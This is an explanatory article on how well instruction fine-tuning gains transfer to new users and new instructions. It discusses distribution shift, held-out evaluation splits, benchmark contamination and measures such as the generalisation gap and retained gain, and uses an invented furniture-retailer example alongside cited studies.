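# Out-of-distribution generalisation of instruction fine-tuning: why gains on seen users and instructions may not transfer to new ones

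## What does it mean for an instruction or a user to be new to a fine-tuned model?

Instruction fine-tuning trains a language model further, either on requests paired with good responses or on judgements of the model's own responses, so that it answers questions and carries out tasks rather than just continuing text. The training examples come from a limited set of instructions and people, but the finished assistant may receive any request from anyone. Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well on requests or for people unlike those in the training data. How well the gains of fine-tuning transfer depends partly on what counts as unlike, and researchers use "new" for quite different situations.

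A furniture retailer might fine-tune an assistant on requests from its own staff and later offer it to the public. Only some of the public's requests will resemble the staff's, and a few will match them word for word but need a different answer.

### From base model to assistant

The retailer starts from a base model, meaning the model before this fine-tuning. Its developer made it by pretraining, which adjusts a neural network's weights so that it predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The resulting model contains a great deal of information but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that responds to "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, about Germany and then Italy, because a list of questions is a plausible continuation.

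In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), staff write requests and good responses to them, and training makes the model more likely to reproduce those responses word by word. SFT minimises the average of −log p(y|x) over these examples, where p(y|x) is the probability the model gives to response y after request x.

Many qualities of a good response are easier to recognise than to write down, so developers also collect comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two responses to the same request. A reward model, trained on many such choices, assigns each response a score, and the difference between two scores gives the log odds that a person would prefer one response to the other. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the assistant generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too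 far from the starting model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. The retailer could use RLVR for delivery charges, which are either right or wrong.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the early pattern by using about 13,000 requests for SFT, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Recipes have since grown, and Lambert describes a common 2026 arrangement in which a developer gives one model general SFT, trains several specialist copies of it with more SFT and reinforcement learning, and merges their skills into a final model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra draws on more than ten specialists. The fine-tuning data of such a model consists of several collections, and a request missing from one may be common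 in another.

### New compared with what?

A distribution here is a rule that assigns a probability to each pair of a request and its right response. The staff's requests, paired with the responses that suit the staff, follow one distribution. In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the fine-tuning data but are different examples. The retailer could get ID test data by setting aside a tenth of the staff requests before training. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a source that differs from that of the fine-tuning data in some stated way.

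An instruction can be new to a model's fine-tuning data but covered in pretraining, or the reverse. Suppose a retailer fine-tunes a model on requests from its staff, and a customer then asks it for a letter disputing a parking fine. No member of staff ever asked for one, but the web is full of such letters, so pretraining will have covered them. The retailer's internal stock codes are routine in the fine-tuning data but probably absent from pretraining.

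*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows how much it can matter whether an instruction is new to the whole model or only to its fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 only on poems, then gave it general requests, such as for recipes. A language model judged the responses against those of a copy that had received ordinary instruction fine-tuning. The poetry-tuned model won about 23% of the comparisons and the untouched base model won 2.4%, where 50% would mean equal quality. Recipes were out-of-distribution for the fine-tuning but, as the researchers point out, not for the pretraining. In case Llama 2's developer had already mixed instructions and responses into the pretraining text, the team repeated the test on OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included any, and got a similar result (about 22% against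 4.7%).

Success on a request that fine-tuning never covered is weak evidence that fine-tuning taught a general skill, because it may instead have brought out something the model had already learned in pretraining. Xiao and Zhu (2026) raise the same possibility in *Foundations of Large Language Models* and add that outsiders can seldom settle it, since they don't know what the pretraining text contained. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, and then fail when the goals or the form of the interaction change.

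Guaranteeing that an input is new to all of a model's training requires a contrived setup. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trained a small character-level model from scratch on machine-written children's stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then inserted typos into the test stories. Nobody can do this with a commercial model. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how researchers test language systems on unfamiliar data, uses the term "assumed shift" for the usual situation, in which a study assumes that training and test data differ without checking.

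The fine-tuning data is the practical reference point for deciding what is new to a fine-tuned assistant, with the base model's performance as a comparison. Here, "new" means new relative to the fine-tuning data unless a passage specifies pretraining.

### Levels of novelty for instructions

Xiao and Zhu split a request into an instruction (what to do) and an input (the material to do it to). A model can generalise to fresh inputs under one instruction and still fail when the instruction itself changes. Changes to the instruction also come in sizes. Suppose the retailer's staff often asked for summaries of complaint emails:

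| Level | What a member of the public asks | What differs from the staff's data |
|---|---|---|
| New example of a known task | "Summarise this complaint email," with an email the model has not met | The input only |
| Reworded instruction | "What's the gist of this email?" | The wording |
| New output constraint | "Summarise it in exactly 25 words, without names" | The required form of the response |
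| New task | "Summarise this podcast transcript" | The job, though the model has practised other kinds of summary |
| New family of tasks | "Translate this email into Welsh" | The whole kind of work |

*OPT-IML* (2022), a large study of instruction fine-tuning, built three of these levels into one benchmark. It gathered more than 1,500 training tasks from eight existing collections. It withheld some task categories entirely, some individual tasks from other categories, and some examples of the tasks used for training. To check for leaks, people inspected each pair of training and test tasks where more than 1% of the test task's examples shared a run of 13 tokens with the training task. There were around 14,000 such pairs.

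Even with that care, the levels overlap. The collections behind *OPT-IML* include several versions of a task in which the model chooses the more likely cause or effect of an event. One version defines the task at length and requires the answer "1" or "2". Another contains only a short question about the effect and requires the sentence itself. This is nominally a rewording, but it also changes the required form of the answer. Some supposed rewordings even changed the task from answering questions to writing them, and the researchers removed those by hand.

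Whether a test involves a new family or only a new task also depends on how tasks are grouped. One of the source collections divided question answering into several families where another had just one, and *OPT-IML* adopted the coarser scheme. Under the finer scheme, some tests of a new task in a familiar family would have counted as tests of a new family, even with the same model and the same score. Two studies can therefore reach different conclusions about whether models handle "unseen task categories" even when their measurements agree.

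*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (Kung and Peng, 2023) distinguishes early instruction-tuned models tested on new tasks from those tested only on new instructions. Tk-Instruct was trained on 756 tasks and tested on 119 others. Alpaca was trained on 52,000 varied instructions and tested on 252 others, with neither set divided into tasks. Alpaca's results therefore can't show that it handled new tasks, only new instructions, because nobody had established which tasks its training data covered.

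### Levels of novelty for people

Users can also be new to different degrees. The mildest case is a new conversation with a seen user, whose earlier data was used in training. An unseen user from the same group, such as an employee who joined the retailer after data collection ended, is further from the training users. A user from a new group, such as one of the retailer's customers, is the furthest.

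Research on personalised models, which try to write as a particular person would, has standard tests for the first two. *LongLaMP* (Kumar, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from emails, paper abstracts, product reviews and Reddit posts. Its "temporal setting" generally tests the model on the latest text by people whose earlier text it trained on. In its "user setting", no person appears in both training and test data. *Reflective Personalization Optimization* (2025) uses the same two splits on an earlier benchmark, LaMP, with 100 people for training and 50 different people for testing.

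In the user setting of *LongLaMP*, an "unseen" user is someone whose writing was not used in training, but the software can still retrieve that person's earlier documents at test time and give them to the model. A first-time visitor to the retailer's website has no earlier documents to retrieve. The unseen users also come from the same pool as the seen ones; for example, both groups include Amazon reviewers. A good score in the user setting is therefore evidence of how well the model will serve the employee who joined late, but very little evidence of how well it will serve the customers.

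To test a model on a new group of users, someone has to decide which differences define a group (age, country, language, occupation, relation to the company) and record them. This is easy to overlook. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took its customers from a waiting list whose first members were its own employees, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that this biased the eventual user base towards the company's own networks.

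### A change in what people ask, and a change in what they want

A new instruction and a new person can cause trouble for different reasons, and a little notation separates them. The probability of meeting request x together with right response y factors into two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x)

Here p(y|x) describes which responses y are right for a request x, whereas in SFT it described which responses the model tends to give. Fine-tuning tries to make the model's distribution match the distribution of right responses.

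An input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, the public asks more about deliveries and less about payroll, but the correct delivery charge is the same whoever asks. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) studies a naturally occurring form of this shift, in which real users' prompts drift after release away from the prompts in the instruction fine-tuning data.

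A preference shift is a change in p(y|x), meaning that the right response to the same request changes. This can happen even with a user seen in training. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* calls this label shift and gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. Disagreement between annotators also produces it. For assistants, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, list region, demographics, language and changing culture as sources, and note that training methods rely on fixed datasets while preferences change.

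The retailer's public launch probably changes both parts at once. It is still useful to separate them, because a more capable model can overcome an input shift but not a preference shift if it lacks the relevant information. For example, an employee who types "How do I cancel an order?" wants the steps in the back-office system, while a customer who types it wants to know where the button is on the account page. Let q be the probability that the model gives the employee's answer. Employees then get what they want with probability q, and customers with probability 1 − q at best, so the two rates can't add up to more than 1, whatever the size of the model. Fine-tuning on staff requests pushes q towards 1, which is the right result for staff. But if nine in ten of the people asking after the launch are customers, the success rate on this prompt falls from nearly 100% to about 10%.

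Nobody in this example changed their mind. Writing u for the person who asks, the overall pattern of right responses is an average over askers:

p(y|x) = Σ p(u|x) · p(y|x, u), summed over u

Here only the mix of people, p(u|x), has changed. Siththaranjan and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, named this problem "hidden context": people's choices depend on something the learning system does not observe. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) covers the case where the hidden variable is the group a person belongs to. Averaging over such groups makes a model fit their wishes less well, and how much less depends on how far those wishes diverge.

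There are several ways to avoid this problem, each of which changes the setup. The assistant could give both answers, if staff and customers accept a longer response and the back-office steps aren't confidential. It could ask who is asking. Or the retailer could label each request "staff" or "customer", which makes u part of x. According to *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, adding such an indicator converts a label shift into a covariate shift, and may remove the shift entirely if both indicators occur in training. But the retailer's data contain only staff, so a "customer" label would itself be a new input, and the model would have to work out from pretraining what customers tend to want.

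### Raters and users

"User" is also ambiguous, because the users who send requests to the assistant can also be raters, who write or judge responses for training. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) notes that developers often gather comparisons opportunistically, from users who write the prompts and then evaluate the responses. In that case, a new person brings both new requests and new tastes, and either could cause a drop in performance.

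Customers wrote most of the prompts for InstructGPT, while about 40 contractors wrote and compared responses, guessing at what each customer had meant. OpenAI divided its data by customer account, so the test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training set. Those customers were unseen users, but the contractors who judged the main tests belonged to the team that had produced the training data. Such a test can detect an input shift but can hardly detect a preference shift, because the original team still decides what counts as a good response. For that reason, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* also reports judgements from a separate group of contractors who had supplied no training data, though OpenAI hired them through the same vendors as the first group.

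## How is the gap between seen and unseen measured?

To test a model on new users or new instructions, researchers have to hold out all the data from some people, instructions or task families, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT's customers. Splitting the rows at random puts the same people and instructions in both the training and test sets. Suppose 50 of the retailer's employees contributed 100 requests each, and the retailer sets aside a random tenth of the 5,000 rows. A typical employee then has about ten requests in the test set and ninety in the training set, so the test score measures performance on seen users only. To test the model on unseen users, the retailer must keep every request from, say, ten employees out of training.

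### Splitting by person and by instruction

A model tends to score higher on its own training examples than on new ones. If the retailer compared the model's scores on the 40 remaining employees' training requests with its scores on the ten other employees' requests, the difference would mix the effect of new people with the effect of new examples. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) separate the two effects with a three-way split in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* They set aside a share of the people, such as 20%, and then a share of each remaining person's data. This leaves a training set and two test sets, one from seen people and one from unseen people. Both test sets contain new examples, so any difference between their scores comes from the people.

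Instructions have to be held out too. To find out how the assistant handles translation requests it never trained on, the retailer has to remove all such requests from the training data, including those from seen employees, and keep them for testing. Combining this with the split by person gives four test sets: seen or new people, each with seen or new instructions.

How far the held-out instructions lie from the training data also matters. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of reasoning problems that lets researchers withhold 28 subtasks, 19 tasks or 7 whole categories. To check that these levels differ, the team fitted a small predictor to a model's accuracies on familiar tasks and used it to forecast the accuracies on withheld ones. The forecasts explained 91% of the variation on familiar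 subtasks, 68% on withheld subtasks, 38% on withheld tasks and 15% on withheld categories, so a good result on new subtasks is little guide to performance on new categories.

Labels such as "OOD" still need checking by hand. Four of the five task types in the paper's breakdown of out-of-distribution results, including elementary maths and Boolean expressions, also appear by name in its list of in-distribution subtasks. These may be different subtasks with the same names, but the names alone aren't enough to tell.

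### How test material leaks into training

Near-duplicates are the simplest way for test data to leak into training data. Public collections of instructions borrow from one another and from benchmarks, so a test question can appear in the training data with a few words changed. In *Tülu 3*, an account of how they fine-tuned a family of open models, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) searched for runs of eight tokens that a test prompt shared with a training prompt. They counted a test prompt as overlapping if such runs covered more than half of its tokens, and a training collection as contaminated if it overlapped with more than 2% of any benchmark. The search caught maths problems that differed from test problems only in their numbers. The team removed 11.3% of the examples from one maths collection.

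This kind of search misses paraphrases. The team also tried comparing the meaning of prompts using numerical representations, but could not reliably tell a reworded test question from a different question on the same subject.

Templates shared between training and test data leak information even when no sentence appears in both. IFEval is a benchmark of output constraints that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs, and it uses 25 types of constraint. For training, Lambert and colleagues had a language model write 29,980 prompts with constraints of those same 25 types. They also built IFEval-OOD, which tests 52 other constraints. When they trained the 8-billion-parameter SFT model without their synthetic data, which included these prompts along with maths and coding problems, its IFEval score fell from 72.8 to 53.6. Its IFEval-OOD score barely changed, from 17.6 to 18.0.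 Someone who looked only at IFEval would have concluded that the synthetic data greatly improved the model's ability to follow constraints in general.

Developers can also overfit to a benchmark without training on anything like it. Each time a team keeps a data mixture or model version because it scored well, the choice favours whatever that benchmark rewards. Lambert and colleagues picked the final version of their 8-billion-parameter model by its scores on IFEval and MATH, a set of competition maths problems. To measure how much such choices had distorted their results, they split their benchmarks into a development suite, which they consulted while building the models, and an unseen suite, whose scores they did not look at until the end. Both suites cover knowledge, reasoning, maths, coding and instruction following, but only the development suite includes safety tests.

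For each of the five skills, the team then compared one development test with one unseen test. Between SFT and the final version, the 8-billion-parameter model gained an average of 3.9 points on the development tests and 2.5 on the unseen ones. The 70-billion-parameter model gained 2.6 on the development tests and 3.4 on the unseen ones. On average, the benefits of decisions made after SFT carried over to the unseen tests, but the result in maths was poor. The smaller model gained 12.2 points on MATH and 3.1 on its unseen counterpart. The unseen tests are also unseen only for Tülu 3, because the developers of the other models in the comparison may have used the same benchmarks during development.

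A team that wants to choose settings for new users needs another held-out group besides the test group. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets whose test data differ from the training data for some real-world reason, provides one. In its wildlife dataset, for example, the photos for training, choosing settings and testing come from three separate sets of cameras.

### The generalisation gap and the retained gain

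The final 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model averaged 68.8 on those five development tests and 32.4 on the five unseen ones. The unseen coding test is the hard subset of a difficult benchmark, and the model would probably have scored lower there however it was trained, so the drop of about half doesn't measure how much of its ability failed to transfer.

Two measures are in use for the comparison, and they treat this problem differently. Let A be a score after fine-tuning and B the base model's score on the same test. The generalisation gap is

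G = A(ID) − A(OOD)

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) use this measure in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They tested instruction-following models that another group had released, so they generated a new ID test set using the same procedure that had produced the training set. This excluded any examples the other group had already used to train or select its models.

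The retained gain compares improvements instead of final scores:

R = [A(OOD) − B(OOD)] / [A(ID) − B(ID)]

A retained gain of 100% means that fine-tuning helped as much on new data as on familiar data, and 0% means that it did not help on new data at all. A negative value means it did harm. (This assumes that the ID score went up.)

The two measures can give very different results, as two experiments from 2026 show. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to work out a general strategy from a few solved examples before attempting a new problem. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model with RLVR on arithmetic word problems with one to five inference steps, then tested it on longer ones. The table gives accuracies in per cent. For the word problems, the ID column is a simple average over the five training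 lengths, and the OOD column is the accuracy on eight-step problems.

| Experiment | ID, before → after | OOD, before → after | Generalisation gap | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 29.3 → 64.7 | 53.3 → 63.0 | 1.7 points | 27% |
| Mordig and colleagues | 63.6 → 96.2 | 18 → 71 | 25.2 points | 163% |

By the generalisation gap, the strategy model transferred almost perfectly and the arithmetic model poorly. The retained gain reverses the ranking. A little algebra explains why:

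G = [B(ID) − B(OOD)] + [gain(ID) − gain(OOD)]

The gap between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) scores after fine-tuning equals the base model's gap plus the ID gain minus the OOD gain. In the strategy experiment, the base model scored 24 points higher on the OOD problems, but the ID gain was about 26 points larger than the OOD gain, so the two scores ended up nearly equal. In the arithmetic experiment, the base model scored about 46 points lower on long problems, and training removed nearly half of that difference.

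The retained gain more directly measures how much of a gain survives, while a user who cares only about the quality of the answers will look at the OOD score itself. The retained gain is less reliable when the ID score has little room to rise. The Llama model already solved 95% of one-step problems before training, which pushed its retained gain above 100%. When the ID gain is close to zero, small errors in either score can change the ratio greatly. It is safest to publish all four scores so that readers can calculate either measure.

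### When the user and the instruction are both new

An invented example shows why the retailer should test all four combinations of people and instructions. Suppose the scores, out of 100, come out as follows:

| Test set | Base model | After fine-tuning | Gain | Generalisation gap | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen users, seen instructions | 60 | 80 | 20 | – | – |
| Seen users, new instructions | 58 | 72 | 14 | 8 | 70% |
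| New users, seen instructions | 60 | 74 | 14 | 6 | 70% |
| New users, new instructions | 58 | 61 | 3 | 19 | 15% |

New instructions alone reduce the gain from 20 points to 14, and so do new users alone. If the two losses added up, the gain with both would be 20 − 6 − 6 = 8 points. If each shift preserved 70% of the remaining gain, it would be 20 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 9.8 points. The actual gain is 3 points, so the two shifts together remove 17 points, 5 more than the sum of their separate losses.

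A loss like this could arise if the assistant had been using one kind of familiarity to make up for the lack of the other. It can guess what an unfamiliar request is for if it is familiar with the employee, and it needs to know less about the person if the request is familiar. It can't compensate in either way when a new customer makes an unfamiliar request. A retailer that tested each shift separately would have found 70% of the gain intact both times and might well have launched the assistant, even though members of the public will often be new users making unfamiliar requests.

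The measures also disagree in a smaller way in this example. The generalisation gap is larger for new instructions (8 points) than for new users (6 points), but fine-tuning helped equally in both cases. The base model already had this 2-point difference.

### Failure to transfer or lack of ability

A small gain on new data may occur because fine-tuning failed to bring out an ability the model has, or because the model lacks the ability. For example, a model pretrained on very little Welsh will answer Welsh requests badly no matter how much it is fine-tuned on English ones.

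Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, propose two measures that tell these explanations apart. They studied reward models, which had to choose the response that better followed an instruction. Three accuracies on the new (target) data go into the calculation:

- S, after training on the original (source) data
- T, after training on examples of the target data itself
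- Z, without any fine-tuning

T serves as an estimate of what the model can do. To obtain it, the team tried seven training methods with up to 650 target examples and took the best result. For Z, the untuned model "chose" whichever response it found more predictable as text. Elicitation (El) is then the share of the model's ability that source training brought out, and differential elicitation (DE) counts only the improvement over the untuned model:

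El = S / T

DE = (S − Z) / T

Suppose the retailer trains a reward model on English comparisons and then tests it in Welsh and Spanish. In both languages S is 62% and Z is 55%, so the score and the gain are the same. But T is 65% in Welsh and 90% in Spanish. Elicitation in Welsh is therefore 62/65, or 95%, which means the model is already close to its limit and needs to learn more of the language. In Spanish it is 62/90, or 69%, so the English data failed to bring out much of the model's ability.

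Differential elicitation is 11% in Welsh and 8% in Spanish. These figures look low partly because differential elicitation can't reach 100% if the untuned model has any success. Its maximum, when S equals T, is 1 − Z/T, which is 39% for Spanish. It is therefore better suited to comparing training methods on the same target than to judging a single model. Elicitation, by contrast, can look high even for random guessing. With two responses to choose from, guessing is right 50% of the time, which gives an elicitation of 77% in Welsh.

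Clymer and colleagues point out two ways T can mislead. Training on the target examples may teach the model a new skill instead of revealing one it already had, and they found signs of this on some simple algorithmic tasks. The target data may also contain a shortcut. In their tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), particular prompts gave away the right answer, so they made a cleaned version of the data for measuring T. In both cases T comes out too high, which makes successful transfer look like a failure.

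### Separating new people from new examples

The three-way split of Yuan and colleagues comes from federated learning, in which many devices train one model together without sending their data to a central store. Each participating device is a "client", and many clients of the finished model never take part in training. The split yields two gaps. The out-of-sample gap is the extra error on new examples from participating clients, compared with their training examples. The participation gap is the extra error on clients who did not participate, compared with new examples from those who did. *Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) writes the total as one sum:

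error(unseen people) − error(training data) = [error(unseen people) − error(seen people, new examples)] + [error(seen people, new examples) − error(training data)]

The first bracket is the participation gap. It corresponds to the generalisation gap for new users, because the ID score is already measured on new examples.

Yuan and colleagues measured both gaps on six tasks. In one, a model that recognised handwritten letters and digits got 91.8% right on its training data, 86.3% on new characters by the same writers and 85.4% on characters by new writers. The out-of-sample gap was therefore 5.5 points and the participation gap 0.9. In federated training, the participation gap did not exceed 3 points on any task.

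Those small numbers are only limited reassurance for the retailer. The researchers assumed that participants and non-participants come from the same population, which is true of the late-joining employee but not of the customers. Also, for most of their tasks, including handwriting, the right answer doesn't depend on the user. A "7" is a 7 whoever wrote it, so new writers involve an input shift but hardly any preference shift.

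Using invented clients can hide the participation gap. Researchers who lack data from real individuals often divide a dataset among invented clients, for example by giving one client many handwritten 3s and another many 8s. When Yuan and colleagues did this with the handwriting data, they found almost no participation gap, although the same data grouped by real writer had a clear one. The invented clients differed in which digits they held, while real writers also differ in style. A test of an assistant on simulated users could similarly miss the gap if those users vary only in the topics they ask about.

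### Users for whom the model does badly

An average over users can hide a group for whom the model hardly works. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the spread of scores across users as well as the mean. In their experiments, the unseen clients tended to have a longer tail of low scores.

*WILDS* includes a benchmark in which a model reads an Amazon review and predicts how many stars the reviewer gave. No reviewer appears in both the training and test data. The official score is the accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile, so the model does worse for only a tenth of reviewers. A standard model reached 71.9% on average and 53.8% at the tenth percentile. This 18-point difference measures how much accuracy varies among unseen reviewers, not the gap between seen and unseen ones. Measuring that gap would require comparing tenth-percentile accuracy for the two groups.

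Star ratings are a better analogy for assistants than handwriting, because two reviewers can write much the same words and give different stars. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) uses the review dataset for that reason, with 1,334 unseen reviewers and 75 reviews from each. It reports both the average and the tenth percentile. However, its main method also gives the model 20 other reviews by the same person, so the model has some information about each reviewer even though none of them appeared in training.

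### How many people a test needs

Answers for the same person tend to succeed or fail together, so a thousand judgements from ten people contain less information about users in general than a thousand from five hundred. Suppose a test covers U randomly chosen users with m labelled responses each, where a label marks a response as right or wrong. The variance of the average accuracy is

Var = σ_u²/U + σ_e²/(U·m)

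Here σ_u² is the variance in accuracy between users and σ_e² is the remaining variance among responses to the same user. Collecting more labels per person shrinks only the second term, so shrinking the first requires more people.

Suppose the average accuracy is 70% and the standard deviation between users is 10 percentage points. A right-or-wrong label with a mean of 0.7 has a total variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Differences between users account for 0.1² = 0.01 of it, which leaves σ_e² = 0.20. With a budget of 2,000 labels, the retailer could arrange the test in several ways:

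| Users | Labels per user | σ_u²/U | σ_e²/(U·m) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 0.00050 | 0.00010 | 2.4 points |
| 200 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00010 | 1.2 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 0.000005 | 0.00010 | 1.0 point |

Treating all 2,000 labels as independent would give a standard error of 1.0 point in every row. With 20 users, the real standard error is more than twice that, and even unlimited labels from those users could not bring it below 2.2 points.

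This matters more when the retailer compares two groups, because the difference includes the errors of both. In the invented example, the score drops by 6 points for new users, from 80 to 74. If we assume for simplicity that the standard errors above apply, the difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points with 20 people in each group, so the drop could easily be chance. With 200 in each, the standard error is about 1.7 points and the drop is hard to dismiss. For gains, the relevant σ_u² is the variation between users in how much fine-tuning helped them. It may be smaller, since some users' requests are hard for both the base model and the tuned model.

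A reliable tail measure needs many people and many labels from each, so it takes far more labels in total than a reliable average. If individual accuracies follow a roughly normal distribution, the true tenth percentile in this example is about 57%. With ten labels per person, chance spreads the observed accuracies so widely that the tenth percentile appears to be about 48%. With 100 labels per person, it appears to be near 56%, but in a sample of 20 people that estimate depends on the two or three with the lowest scores.

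The same formula applies to instructions, with tasks in place of users. Ten thousand responses to five new instructions still sample only five instructions. Training data seem to involve a similar trade-off. Yuan and colleagues held the total number of handwriting examples fixed and compared 128 examples from each of 5% of the writers with 8 examples from each of 80%. Using more writers gave better accuracy for both seen and unseen writers.

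### Other reasons for a lower score

A score can fall on new data for reasons unrelated to transfer, most commonly because the new test is harder. *WILDS* gives the example of a model that counts heads of wheat in photographs, trained in Europe and tested in North America. If wheat grows more densely in the test fields, even a model trained there will miss more heads. The ideal comparison is with a second model trained on data from the test fields, but this requires a lot of labelled data from the new setting, and *WILDS* never had enough.

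One way to measure the gap is to compare a model with a second one trained on a mixture of data from before and after the shift. In one dataset, the task is to identify buildings and land use in satellite images. A model trained on images from before 2013 got 58.3% right in its worst region of the world on images from those years, and 32.3% on images from 2016 onwards, a drop of 26.0 points. A model trained on the same number of images, half of them from the later period, reached 48.6% on the later images, 16.3 points more than the first model. Roughly 10 of the 26 points therefore seem to reflect harder images. But the mixed model had to fit both periods, so a model trained only on recent images might have done better still, and the shift may account for more than 16.3 points.

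The retailer could do the same by fine-tuning one copy of the assistant on staff data and another on an equal amount of mixed staff and customer data, then testing both on customers. The base model's score, which is used to calculate the retained gain, is a control that needs no extra fine-tuning. But it only measures how hard the new test is for a model without fine-tuning.

A language model often judges the responses. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each response with a reference answer and reported how often the response won. This win rate can fall on a new test simply because the reference answers there are better. The judge may also be biased towards longer answers, so Hewitt and colleagues used win rates corrected for length.

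A judge's reliability can change with the task. Lambert and colleagues compared several automatic methods with human judgements of responses from 16 models. A language model agreed best with people on nine of eleven kinds of task. For fact-checking and for questions without a supplied text, a simpler measure of similarity to a human-written answer did better. The final combination of methods agreed with the majority of human judges 69.4% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other (67%).

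Unreliable judging can create a gap or hide one. Suppose an assistant gives the better response in 80% of comparisons, on familiar and new tasks alike. If the judge makes no mistakes on familiar tasks but picks the wrong response 30% of the time on new ones, the measured win rate on new tasks is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62%, which creates a false gap of 18 points. If the judge is wrong 30% of the time on both, a real drop from 80% to 60% is measured as a drop from 62% to 54%. Checking a sample of judgements against people, separately for familiar and new data, would expose either problem. For new users, the checkers should come from the new group, or the check will miss a shift in preferences.

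Finally, a changed answer format can look like lost ability, because a program that marks answers has to find them first. Lambert and colleagues noticed that models often didn't follow the answer format shown in the examples in a MATH prompt, so they made the program look for the answer in three ways. This alone raised some scores by up to 10 points. Wording the prompt differently had an even larger effect on DeepMind Mathematics, the unseen maths test. With identical weights, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct scored 21.2% when the prompt consisted of worked examples and 54.7% when it explained the task and the answer format.

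The same cause probably explains much of Tülu 3's weak transfer in maths. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and the models kept using LaTeX on DeepMind Mathematics, which does not require it. The marking program then failed to recognise some of the answers. A more tolerant program would recover those points, but not all of the loss, because using LaTeX also interfered with the models' intermediate reasoning. Scoring the answers under both strict and tolerant rules, and counting those the program could not read, helps separate marking problems from reasoning problems. However, the strict score is the right measure if the user asked for a particular format.

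## Does training on some tasks help with tasks the model was never trained on?

Usually it does, and the gains can be large, but they depend heavily on how varied the training tasks are. Researchers still disagree about whether fine-tuning teaches a model new skills or mostly brings out what it learned in pretraining.

### Early gains on held-out tasks

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), which introduced a model called FLAN, Google researchers rewrote 62 existing datasets as instructions and sorted them into twelve clusters by type of task. They withheld one cluster at a time, trained a model on the rest and tested it on the withheld cluster "zero-shot", meaning with an instruction but no worked examples. Training on the other clusters improved the model's performance on the withheld one. A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*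 (2021) introduced T0, which often beat models many times its size on unseen tasks. Training T0 on many different prompts improved its performance on those tasks.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, measured how close this kind of training comes to training on the target tasks. They collected 1,616 tasks, set aside twelve categories for testing and trained Tk-Instruct on the remaining tasks. For comparison, they trained another model on 1,000 examples of each English test task. The scores below, out of 100, measure how closely the wording of a response matches a reference answer. All four models are versions of the same 11-billion-parameter base model, T5.

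| Model | Score on 119 English test tasks |
|---|---|
| T5 without instruction fine-tuning | 30.2 |
| T0 | 32.3 |
| Tk-Instruct | 62.0 |
| T5 trained on the test tasks | 74.3 |

Copying the answer from a worked example in the prompt would have scored 28.5, so the untuned T5 could hardly do these tasks. Training on other tasks raised its score by 31.8 points, and training on the test tasks raised it by 44.1. Tk-Instruct, the model trained on other tasks, therefore achieved 72% of the gain from training on the test tasks.

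T0 gained only 2 points, although it too had trained on a large collection of tasks. Wang and colleagues suspect this was because of the style of the instructions. T0 had learned from short prompts, while their test gave a full definition of the task and two worked examples. They didn't test this explanation on T0, but an experiment with smaller versions of Tk-Instruct makes it plausible. When the test prompts contained only definitions, a model trained on definitions scored 45.0, while a model trained on pairs of worked examples scored 22.4, even though the tasks and the right answers were identical. Training on both definitions and examples closed most of the gap, with a score of 42.1.

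### What more training tasks add

How much extra training tasks help depends on how far the test task is from the training data. *OPT-IML* shows this with its three levels (new categories, new tasks from partly covered categories, and new examples of trained tasks). The researchers fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter model on between 16 and 1,531 tasks, always including the tasks for the third level. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, so a model trained on more tasks saw fewer examples of each. The table gives some zero-shot scores, again out of 100.

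| Level | Test category | 16 tasks | 256 tasks | 1,531 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully held out | Cause and effect | 17.1 | 51.2 | 62.1 |
| Fully held out | Word analogies | 8.3 | 9.1 | 13.5 |
| Partly held out | Question answering | 15.3 | 36.6 | 65.1 |
| Partly held out | Reasoning | 4.5 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
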